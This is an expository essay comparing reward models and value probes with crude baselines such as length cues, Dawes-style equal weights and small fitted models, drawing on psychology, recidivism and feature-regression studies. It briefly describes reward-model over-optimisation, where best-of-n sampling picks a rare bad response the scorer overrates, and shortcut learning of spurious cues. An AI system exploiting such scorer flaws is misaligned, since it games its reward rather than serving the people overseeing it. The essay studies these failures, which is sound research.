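# Do models said to have learned human values beat crude baselines?

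## What the claim is and what it is compared with

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to train the chatbot, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model stands in for human judges because paying people to score every response the chatbot produces during training would be too expensive.

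Reward models predict human judgements better than chance, and people often describe them as having learned human values. They say the same of chatbots that answer moral questions much as people do. But in many collections of human judgements, people tended to prefer the longer response, so a program that only counts words also beats chance. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned human values. It also doesn't show whether the model beats crude rules such as word counting, or by how much.

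### How a reward model learns from choices

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. The labels can also come from experts, other AI models or automatic checkers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the source of the labels determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

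People supply choices here, not scores, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

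To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number. The model scores both responses in a pair, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the response the person chose. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.13 if the probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

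The usual test is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the scorer ranks the preferred response higher in preference pairs kept out of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that current benchmarks for reward models rely mostly on this measure. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but 25% when there are one correct response and three wrong ones, the format Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly use in *RewardBench 2*. A score of 45% would therefore be below chance on pairs but well above chance in that format.

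Other claims about values concern the inside of a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as truth or deception from a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations and train the classifier to predict the labels.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a deceptive statement, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is similar to pairwise accuracy, but the two responses in a preference pair always answer the same prompt, while an AUC compares every positive example with every negative one. A crude baseline that only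 detects topics can therefore get a high AUC if, for example, the deceptive statements in a test are about money and the honest ones are about the weather.

### Three things that "learned human values" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims:

1. The model predicts which option people will choose.
2. The model represents the reasons for which people choose it.
3. The model is safe to optimise, so that a system trained to get high scores from it will do what people want.

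Pairwise accuracy is direct evidence only of how well a model predicts preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation, which does not imply that human values literally form a single scale. Much AI alignment research makes stronger assumptions in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists RLHF among several methods based on the assumptions that a reward function models human preferences well and that optimising it produces aligned behaviour.

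A robotics experiment shows that a reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly on familiar data and still have learned the wrong reason for them. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated robot movements. In each pair, one movement handled a larger cube and the other a smaller cube, and the label always favoured the larger. Within each task, the larger cube also always had the same colour. On new pairs of this kind, a standard reward model for the picking task reached 98% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. The drop was smaller on the placing task, from 100% to 83%. It was largest when the models worked from camera images, where accuracy on the pulling task fell from 100% to 5%. That is far below guessing, as one would expect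 if the model had learned colour and almost nothing about size. A program generated the labels and the researchers deliberately tied colour to size, so these results do not show how often reward models for text fail in this way.

Philosophers make a related point about moral judgement. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares it with arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake, so its accuracy as a model of people would not make it good at mathematics. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, describes a similar difficulty, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Prediction may be enough for many purposes, and it is for forecasting survey answers, but this argument is weaker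 when the model has to judge situations that its training data did not contain.

There is also some doubt about whose values the scores reflect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces differences between reward models to the language models they were built from. The effect persisted when the experimenters varied the source and amount of preference data.

The claim of safety under optimisation is the most demanding of the three, because optimisation seeks out the responses with the highest scores, and these may be rare in any test set. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt:

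| Response | How often it appears | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from this chatbot, since nearly all of them compare the good response with the fair one. But it gives the bad response the highest score. The simplest way to optimise against a scorer is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. With four draws, average true quality in the example rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With a hundred draws, the bad response appears at least once in 87% of batches and is selected each time, so average quality drops to 0.47.

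This rise and fall also appears in experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against a learned copy of it. The gold score rose at first and then fell. An imperfect reward model need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every response too high by the same amount. Optimising against it does no harm because the ranking of responses is still correct. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses it will find.

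### The crude rivals

Five baselines are common in these comparisons. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are chance, a single cue, equal weights with the correct signs, a small fitted model, and random features. A learned model can tie with any of them, and what a tie shows depends on the baseline.

**Chance** means choosing at random between the options. If a model only matches chance, either it has learned nothing that helps on this test or the labels are too noisy to predict.

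**A single cue** is one surface property of the response, such as its length. Such cues can predict the label even in carefully built benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labelled data for shortcuts and applies it to *RewardBench 2*. Length and formatting were the main shortcuts in the part of the benchmark that tests whether answers stay on topic. In the part on factual accuracy, headings in the text predicted the label. In the part on safety, apologetic refusals predicted it with a precision of 1.00, meaning that the cue was never wrong where it applied. If a reward model only matches the accuracy of such a cue, the test provides no evidence that the model has learned anything beyond the cue. The model may still have done so, because two scorers can have the same accuracy but make their mistakes on different pairs.

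**Equal weights with the correct signs** is a baseline that scores a response on several features, such as ratings of its helpfulness, accuracy and rudeness. It standardises each feature to the same average and spread, weights it +1 if people like it and −1 if they dislike it, and adds up the results. This equal-weight rule is the simplest of the sign-correct baselines; others give the weights the right signs but random sizes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made such rules famous in the 1970s by showing how well they compete with fitted ones. A tie with this rule would mean that knowing what people like and dislike is enough to match the model, and that whatever the model learned about trade-offs, such as how much rudeness people will accept for how much accuracy, added nothing measurable. That would be more troubling for the claim that the model learned values than a tie with length, because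 disagreements about values are very often about trade-offs.

**A small fitted model** learns its weights from the data, but it has few of them or combines them in a simple way. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a linear reward model with 66% accuracy on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human choices between chatbot responses. GPT-2, a language model fully retrained as a reward model on the same data, reached 62%. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about today's reward models, but it shows that the more elaborate model can lose. If a larger model only ties with a small fitted model, that suggests the learned weights matter on that test and the added complexity does not.

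**Random features** come from an untrained network or from a random projection, which mixes the inputs using random numbers. Different texts still produce different outputs, so a classifier fitted to these features can find patterns in them. This baseline matters most for probes. If the same probe does no better on a trained language model than on an untrained one, its success came from the input text and from fitting the probe, and there is no reason to say that the language model acquired the concept in training. Random features come last in the order because a classifier that uses them can have a great many weights to fit. A small model with well-chosen features may still beat them.

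### The ceiling and the share of attainable gain

A reward model's four-point lead over a rule is not very informative unless we know how much improvement over the rule was possible. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 55% accuracy, which would be a striking success when predicting from past returns whether a stock will go up or down, but dismal when predicting the Earth's movement from the positions of the sun and planets.

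The ceiling is the best score that noise and disagreement in the human labels allow. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs in a test, and people split 56 to 44 on the other half. The best possible scorer always picks the majority answer. It gets 100% on the first half and 56% on the second, so the ceiling is 78%.

Estimating a ceiling from data is harder. When many people have judged the same cases, one can record the most common answer to each case and measure how well it predicts further answers, which Fudenberg and colleagues call table lookup. Pairs of long texts rarely have that many labels. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual substitute, which is to treat the performance of a flexible machine-learning algorithm as the best achievable. This can set the ceiling too low, since a better algorithm may exist.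 The ceiling also depends on the inputs. If raters disagree because they are different sorts of people, a scorer given information about who is judging has a higher ceiling than one given only the text.

With a ceiling in hand, one can define the share of attainable gain:

share of attainable gain = (model score − baseline score) / (ceiling − baseline score)

This is the "completeness" measure from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues' *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), written with accuracies in place of errors. They devised it for economic theories. In the 2019 version of their work, a leading model of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model of how people try to imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

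The measure's original baseline was a naive rule such as guessing at random, but the formula doesn't require one. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which extends the measure, defines the baseline as the performance achievable without the theory being evaluated. For the claim that a model has learned human values, the baseline could equally be a word counter, an equal-weight rule, or random guessing.

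The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Suppose that on an invented test, chance scores 50%, an equal-weight rule 68%, and a reward model 72%, with a ceiling of 78%. The reward model gains 22 of the 28 available points over chance (79%), but 4 of the 10 available points over the equal-weight rule (40%). Both percentages are correct, but reporting only the 79% credits the reward model with 18 points that anyone could have gained by knowing which features people like.

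The smaller figure is also the more fragile one, because it divides a small gap by another small gap. Keeping the other scores fixed and moving only the ceiling gives:

| Ceiling | Share of gain over chance | Share of gain over equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 92% | 67% |
| 78% | 79% | 40% |
| 90% | 55% | 18% |

A ceiling estimate that is too low therefore makes the reward model look better than it is. The sign of the result is less sensitive to this error than its size. When the rival scores higher, as the linear model did against GPT-2, the share is negative for any ceiling above the rival's score.

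## Equal weights and random weights in the prediction of human outcomes

Dawes's work on equal weights came out of research on how well experts predict things like diagnoses and grades. Such a prediction can come from an expert who has seen the patient's test scores or the student's file, or from a formula that uses the same information. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two, and in all of them the formula predicted at least as well as the expert.

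The formula usually comes from linear regression, which picks the weights that maximize the correlation between the weighted sum of the features and the outcome. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls this a proper linear model. In an improper model, the weights come instead from intuition, a rule that makes them all equal, or a random number generator. Improper models did better than the experts too, and sometimes better than regression.

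### The random-weight experiment

The experiment grew out of a puzzling finding that linear formulas fitted to experts' judgements, without using the real outcomes, predicted those outcomes better than the experts did. In 1971 Dawes suggested that experts follow sound principles but apply them unevenly, because they get tired or have just read an unusually strong application. A formula fitted to their judgements would apply the same principles consistently.

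A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes wrote, "I was wrong." If the formulas did well because they captured the experts' principles, formulas with arbitrary weights should do worse, so he asked a research assistant to build some. The assistant reversed features where necessary so that higher values went with higher outcomes, then weighted each feature by the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution. He built 10,000 of these formulas for each dataset. Dawes and Corrigan published the results in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974).

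They covered five studies:

- **Diagnoses.** Twenty-nine clinical psychologists predicted whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. They worked from 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire.
- **Grades, Illinois judges.** Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from 10 features, including test scores and ratings by peers.
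- **Grades, Oregon judges.** Forty-one graduate students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions about the same 90 students.
- **Faculty ratings.** An admissions committee rated applicants to a graduate programme, and faculty rated the students some years later. The formulas used three features: an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college.
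- **Ellipses.** Participants estimated values that the experimenters had computed from each ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness.

The table gives the correlations Dawes reports between predictions and outcomes. "Fitted, new cases" means the researchers fitted the weights on one sample and tested them on another. "Fitted, same cases" is the highest correlation any set of weights could reach on those data.

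| Study | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted, new cases | Fitted, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

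The average random formula beat the average judge in four studies and tied in the fifth. It also did about as well as the formulas fitted to the judges, so the judges' particular principles probably contributed little to those formulas' accuracy. Equal weights did better than both in every study. They have to beat the average random formula, because averaging all the random formulas produces the equal-weight sum and cancels out their individual errors.

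Equal weights predicted grades and faculty ratings better than regression did, but predicted diagnoses much worse. The five rows provide less evidence than five separate samples would, because the two rows on grades use the same students, which makes their last four columns identical. With 90 students, the difference between 0.60 and 0.57 could easily be chance. The admissions committee's 0.19 is based on 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. A sample that small is compatible with any true correlation from about −0.24 to 0.56.

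### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose the true score of a case is a weighted sum of k uncorrelated features, with weights w₁ to wₖ, and each feature is standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The equal-weight rule adds up the features without weighting them.

The correlation between the two sums is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each feature has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so the covariance of the two sums is w₁ + … + wₖ. The variance of the true score is w₁² + … + wₖ², and the variance of the equal-weight sum is k. Therefore

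r = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (√k × √(w₁² + … + wₖ²))

With four features and true weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between the equal-weight score and the true score is 10 / (2 × 5.48), or 0.91, even though the first feature matters four times as much as the last.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, gives an equivalent formula that makes the reason easier to see:

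r² = 1 / (1 + v²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the true weights divided by their mean. The value of r depends only on v, not on the number of features. If the weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, v² is 1/3 and r is 0.87. For r to fall below 0.71, the standard deviation of the weights must exceed their mean, which usually means that one or two features have much larger weights than the rest. For example, weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an r of 0.64.

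The same reasoning explains why random weights do well. With three uncorrelated features, a formula with random weights of the kind Dawes used correlates 0.87 on average with the equal-weight sum. Equal weights reached 0.97 on the ellipses, and 0.87 × 0.97 is 0.84, which matches the table's figure for random weights.

Real features are often correlated, and positive correlations help the equal-weight rule. A student with high test scores tends to have high grades as well, so the errors from underweighting one and overweighting the other partly cancel out. If every pair of features in the 4-3-2-1 example correlates at 0.5, the covariance of the two sums becomes 25 and their variances become 65 and 10. The correlation between the sums rises to 25 / √650, or 0.98.

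Getting a weight's sign wrong lowers the correlation far more than getting its size wrong. If the rule subtracts the most important feature instead of adding it, the top of the fraction becomes −4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 2, and the correlation drops to 0.18 when the features are uncorrelated. When the features have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the drop is smaller, but the result is still only 0.68.

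To compare these numbers with results for reward models, we need to turn them into pairwise accuracy. Take two cases at random and look at the difference between them on each of the two scores. If the differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the two scores rank the pair the same way with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.91, this is 87%. If human choices followed the true score perfectly, the equal-weight rule would get 87% of them right and the true weights would get 100%, which is a large difference.

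But human choices are noisy. Suppose there is enough noise that even the true weights predict only 72.5% of choices. By the same formula, the true score then has a correlation of 0.65 with the noisy quantity that people act on. If the noise is unrelated to the features, the equal-weight rule's correlation with that quantity is 0.65 × r. The results are:

| Scorer | Correlation with true score | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
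|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 100% | 72.5% |
| Equal weights, features correlated at 0.5 | 0.98 | 93.7% | 72.0% |
| Equal weights, uncorrelated features | 0.91 | 86.6% | 70.2% |
| Equal weights, features correlated at −0.3 | 0.53 | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Equal weights, uncorrelated features, largest weight has the wrong sign | 0.18 | 55.8% | 53.8% |

For uncorrelated features, noise shrinks the gap between true and equal weights from 13 points to about 2. With features correlated at 0.5, the gap is half a point, which is too small to detect with many test sets. So when a learned model nearly ties with an equal-weight rule, noise in the labels may be hiding much of the difference between them. This example doesn't cover what happens when a system optimises against the two scores, in which case a small gap in accuracy can matter much more.

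The conversion also works for Dawes's correlations. Given two of the 90 students, the average Illinois judge would pick the one with better grades about 61% of the time. Random weights would be right 67% of the time, regression 69% and equal weights 70%.

### Wainer's theorem and its correction

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976), the statistician Howard Wainer tried to prove that equal weights are almost always good enough. He considered k uncorrelated, standardised features whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to his theorem, replacing all of these weights with 0.5 gives an expected loss of less than k/96 of the outcome's variance.

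The proof starts from the fact that an error of y in a weight loses y² of the variance. Wainer averages y² over the interval but leaves the probability density out of the integral. The density is 2 because the interval is half a unit wide, so the correct average is 1/48 per feature, twice the published figure. With three features, the expected loss is about 6% of the variance, not 3%.

James Laughlin commented on the article in the same journal in 1978, and Rozeboom credits that comment with correcting the theorem. Rozeboom also found a more basic problem with the theorem, that its assumptions can hold for at most three features. When features are uncorrelated, the share of variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which can't exceed 1. If the weights average 0.5, their squares average at least 0.25, so the sum for four features would be 1 if the weights were equal and more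 than 1 if they varied.

Even with three features, the theorem describes unusually predictable outcomes. Three such features would explain about 81% of the variance on average, whereas the best possible weights explained 48% for the grades in Dawes's table and 29% for the faculty ratings. The theorem therefore gives little support to equal weights in practice. Rozeboom's own formula is a better basis for the claim, because it applies to any number of features and shows how the loss grows as the weights become more unequal. *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (Laughlin, 1979) notes that Wainer took a more moderate view of equal weights in a later paper.

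### When fitted weights win

Regression estimates its weights from data, and in a small sample the estimates are unstable. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. His table mostly fits this rule of thumb. The data on grades had 9 students per feature, and equal weights did slightly better. The data on diagnoses had 78 patients per feature, and regression did much better, explaining 21% of the variance against 12% for equal weights. The faculty ratings are a borderline case, because the researchers fitted the weights on only half of the 37 students per feature, which leaves about 18. Equal weights did much better there.

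The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth favoured fitted weights over equal ones once a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differed. Wainer replied that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known exactly. The result on diagnoses is evidence against Wainer's claim, because regression had a substantial lead that held up on new patients.

Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, computed several kinds of weights from each sample, and tested how well each kind predicted the full dataset. They recommended simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. A later study, *Simpler Isn't Better*, used simulations that it describes as realistic and reached the opposite conclusion.

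This dispute matters less for reward models, because developers often have tens of thousands of preference pairs. That is enough to estimate the weights well in a model with only a few features. If such a model only matched equal weights, the reason would have to be something other than too little data, such as similar true weights, positively correlated features or noisy labels.

Fitted weights also have a large advantage when the features are negatively correlated. If every pair in the 4-3-2-1 example correlates at −0.3, the equal-weight rule's correlation with the true score falls to 0.53, and its accuracy on the noisy labels falls to 61.1%. A case that is high on one feature is usually low on others, so the equal-weight total varies little between cases, and the true score depends mostly on which features are high.

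This may be part of why equal weights did poorly on diagnoses. Patients were more likely to be psychotic if they scored high on the schizophrenia and paranoia scales, and less likely if they scored high on the depression scale. Scores on MMPI scales tend to rise together in distressed people, so once the researchers had reversed the depression scale to give it the right sign, it would tend to correlate negatively with the others.

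Negative correlations are also likely where values conflict. People like chatbot answers to be both complete and brief, but a more complete answer is usually less brief. Equal weights are a poor guide to how people would settle such a conflict, unless they happen to care about both equally. A later comparison of equal weights with trained reward models provides some evidence on whether the features people use to rate chatbot responses conflict in this way.

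Equal weights and linear regression both work best when more of a feature is better regardless of the other features. If people enjoy rudeness in a comedy sketch but dislike it in medical advice, no single weight for rudeness will be right in both cases. A neural network can learn such exceptions, but a linear rule can account for them only if someone adds a feature for them.

### What the experts supplied

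Expertise is still useful despite these results. Dawes insists that people are essential, because they choose the features and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. But people are bad at combining the features into an overall judgement. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction requires only choosing the right variables and knowing how to add.

In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the features coded by the same doctors did once Einhorn combined them by regression.

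A very short rule can work if it uses the right features. Dawes describes one that predicts marital happiness from how often a couple makes love minus how often they argue. Among 42 couples in Missouri, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love at least as often as they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love. In a follow-up with 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated at 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither feature alone was a significant predictor. The samples are small, but the outcome is a human evaluation, so the example is closer to reward models than predictions of grades or diagnoses are.

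So an equal-weight rule contains a good deal of human knowledge before any scores are added up. A reward model has to find the relevant features in raw text, whereas the rule gets them from people, or from another AI model that has already rated each response. A tie between the two would therefore not show that finding the features was easy.

Equal weights are sometimes used to choose a policy rather than to make a prediction. In 1974 Denver's police wanted to switch to a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on them. The policymakers chose three: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They could not agree how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The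 city accepted the bullet that scored highest, which stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

Dawes presents this as a success, but adds that only eight bullets were worth considering, since for each of the others some rival was at least as good in every respect and better in one. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Unlike the studies of grades and diagnoses, this case had no outcome to check the weights against. The people involved accepted equal weights, but that doesn't show that the weights accurately described what any of them valued.

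### Reoffending and life outcomes

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which prisoners would succeed on parole by giving them one point for each of 21 favourable factors and adding up the points. US courts now use commercial tools for similar purposes. One of the most common is COMPAS, which, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, uses answers to 137 questions to give a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10.

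In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 members of the public recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, covering sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear classifier using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

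Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results: 64% for participants, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression that used the same information as the participants. They argue that the original design helped its participants by showing them only a few highly predictive facts and telling them after every answer whether they had been right.

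Lin and colleagues then changed these conditions. For violent crime, where only 11% of defendants reoffended, participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody will reoffend.

The methods differed more in how well they ranked people than in accuracy. In another dataset, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, and measured the share of eventual reoffenders that each method ranked in the riskier half. Chance would give 50%. The share was 58% for the participants, 74% for an existing checklist called the LSI-R, and 80% for a regression fitted to the data. The extra facts improved the regression's rankings but barely changed its accuracy, because it gave very few people a risk above 50% and so predicted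 that almost no one would reoffend.

The LSI-R is close to an equal-weight rule, since its total score is the sum of points for individual items. The regression beat it by six points, which gives some idea of how much fitting can add. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the regression also used information such as age and sex and was fitted to local data.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, was a much larger test of complex models. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, and contained almost 13,000 variables. 160 teams used these variables to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a caregiver had lost a job, or a caregiver had taken job training.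 The organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They only slightly beat the crude baseline, a regression on four features chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Unlike Dawes's equal-weight rules, this baseline had fitted weights, but both relied on someone knowing which variables to use.

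*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that these R² values are hard to compare across outcomes. For instance, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff. The narrow lead over the benchmark is easier to interpret because it compares two models on the same outcome, but it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. The teams' algorithms may have missed patterns in the data, or the outcomes may have depended on events the study never recorded. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length to look for the reasons, which 13,000 variables had not been enough to reveal.

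## A few named features against a trained reward model

In the Fragile Families Challenge, four features chosen by an expert predicted outcomes almost as well as models that could use 13,000 variables. Researchers have run similar comparisons on people's choices between chatbot responses. They compare a reward model, which takes the full text as input, with a logistic regression on a short list of named features, such as "more truthful" or "refuses the request".

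Most of these comparisons use HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset on which a linear reward model beat GPT-2. It contains about 169,000 preference pairs, some about how helpful a response is and others about whether it avoids harm.

### Twenty-three features and 52 billion parameters

The near-tie that started this line of work was a by-product of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied why chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, and whether human preference data reward this. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. These included truthfulness, relevance, politeness, humour and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did,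 and 0 if there was no difference.

They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human choice from these values. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it was right 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data gets about 72%.

The two numbers are only roughly comparable. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the regression's accuracy is √(0.713 × 0.287 / 1000), or 1.4 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68.5% to 74.1%. The larger model's figure comes from an earlier Anthropic paper, not from the same 1,000 pairs, so nobody can compare the two models pair by pair. Sharma and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to decide how strongly to shrink the regression's weights towards zero, which may make its reported accuracy slightly too high.

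A bigger problem is that the features are not crude. GPT-4 had to judge which response was more truthful or more relevant, which requires understanding the request and some knowledge of the subject. That is most of what a reward model has to learn. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 partly on human feedback. The comparison was therefore between a 52-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 with 23 extra weights. GPT-4 had the same role as the doctors in Einhorn's study, who coded the features of each biopsy for a regression to combine.

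So the near-tie suggests that combining the features is easy once a capable model has rated them, but not that rating them is easy.

Researchers can read the weights on named features, which is an advantage regardless of accuracy. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of human choices, although truthfulness also helped. No feature changed the predicted chance that a response would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the regression's accuracy must have come from adding up many weak cues.

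### Features found by an algorithm

Sharma and colleagues picked their features from a list that Claude 2, a chatbot from Anthropic, had brainstormed. A list like this can miss things that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm find the features instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each response into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
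2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from only a few active features. It had 32 features to choose from and used about four per pair.
3. Show a language model some pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses. A second model then checks the description on 300 other pairs.
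4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts human choices from the features.

The autoencoder is not given data on which response people preferred, so it finds differences between responses whether or not people care about them. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed the check.

For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset. They report AUCs, with the pairs in which people chose the first response as the positive examples. They analysed seven datasets and give these figures for five of them:

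| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

LMArena is a website where users compare responses from different chatbots. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people had conversations that touched on their values. The Reddit data compare comments with many upvotes to comments with fewer.

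The 67% average covers a wide range, from LMArena, where the features nearly tie with the reward model, to HH-RLHF, where they clearly lose. The reward model is also the ceiling for these percentages. Movva and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters generally did no better, scoring 68.7% against 68.6% on their largest dataset. But a much stronger reward model might raise the ceiling and lower every figure in the last column.

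The Community Alignment data can also be used to test whether the features are people's reasons for choosing or only correlate with their choices. Some participants explained in writing why they preferred a response, and the algorithm never saw these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features seem to capture some of the reasons people give, but a third of the explanations would have matched by chance, and people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

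### Why the results on HH-RLHF differ

Sharma and colleagues' features almost matched a reward model on HH-RLHF, and Movva and colleagues' features achieved only 30% of a reward model's gain. To compare the two results, we first need to convert the AUCs into accuracies. If a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both outcomes, then

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

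where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the reward model on Community Alignment, this formula gives 70%, close to the 68.6% that Movva and colleagues measured. For HH-RLHF, it gives about 71% for the reward model and 56% for the 32 features.

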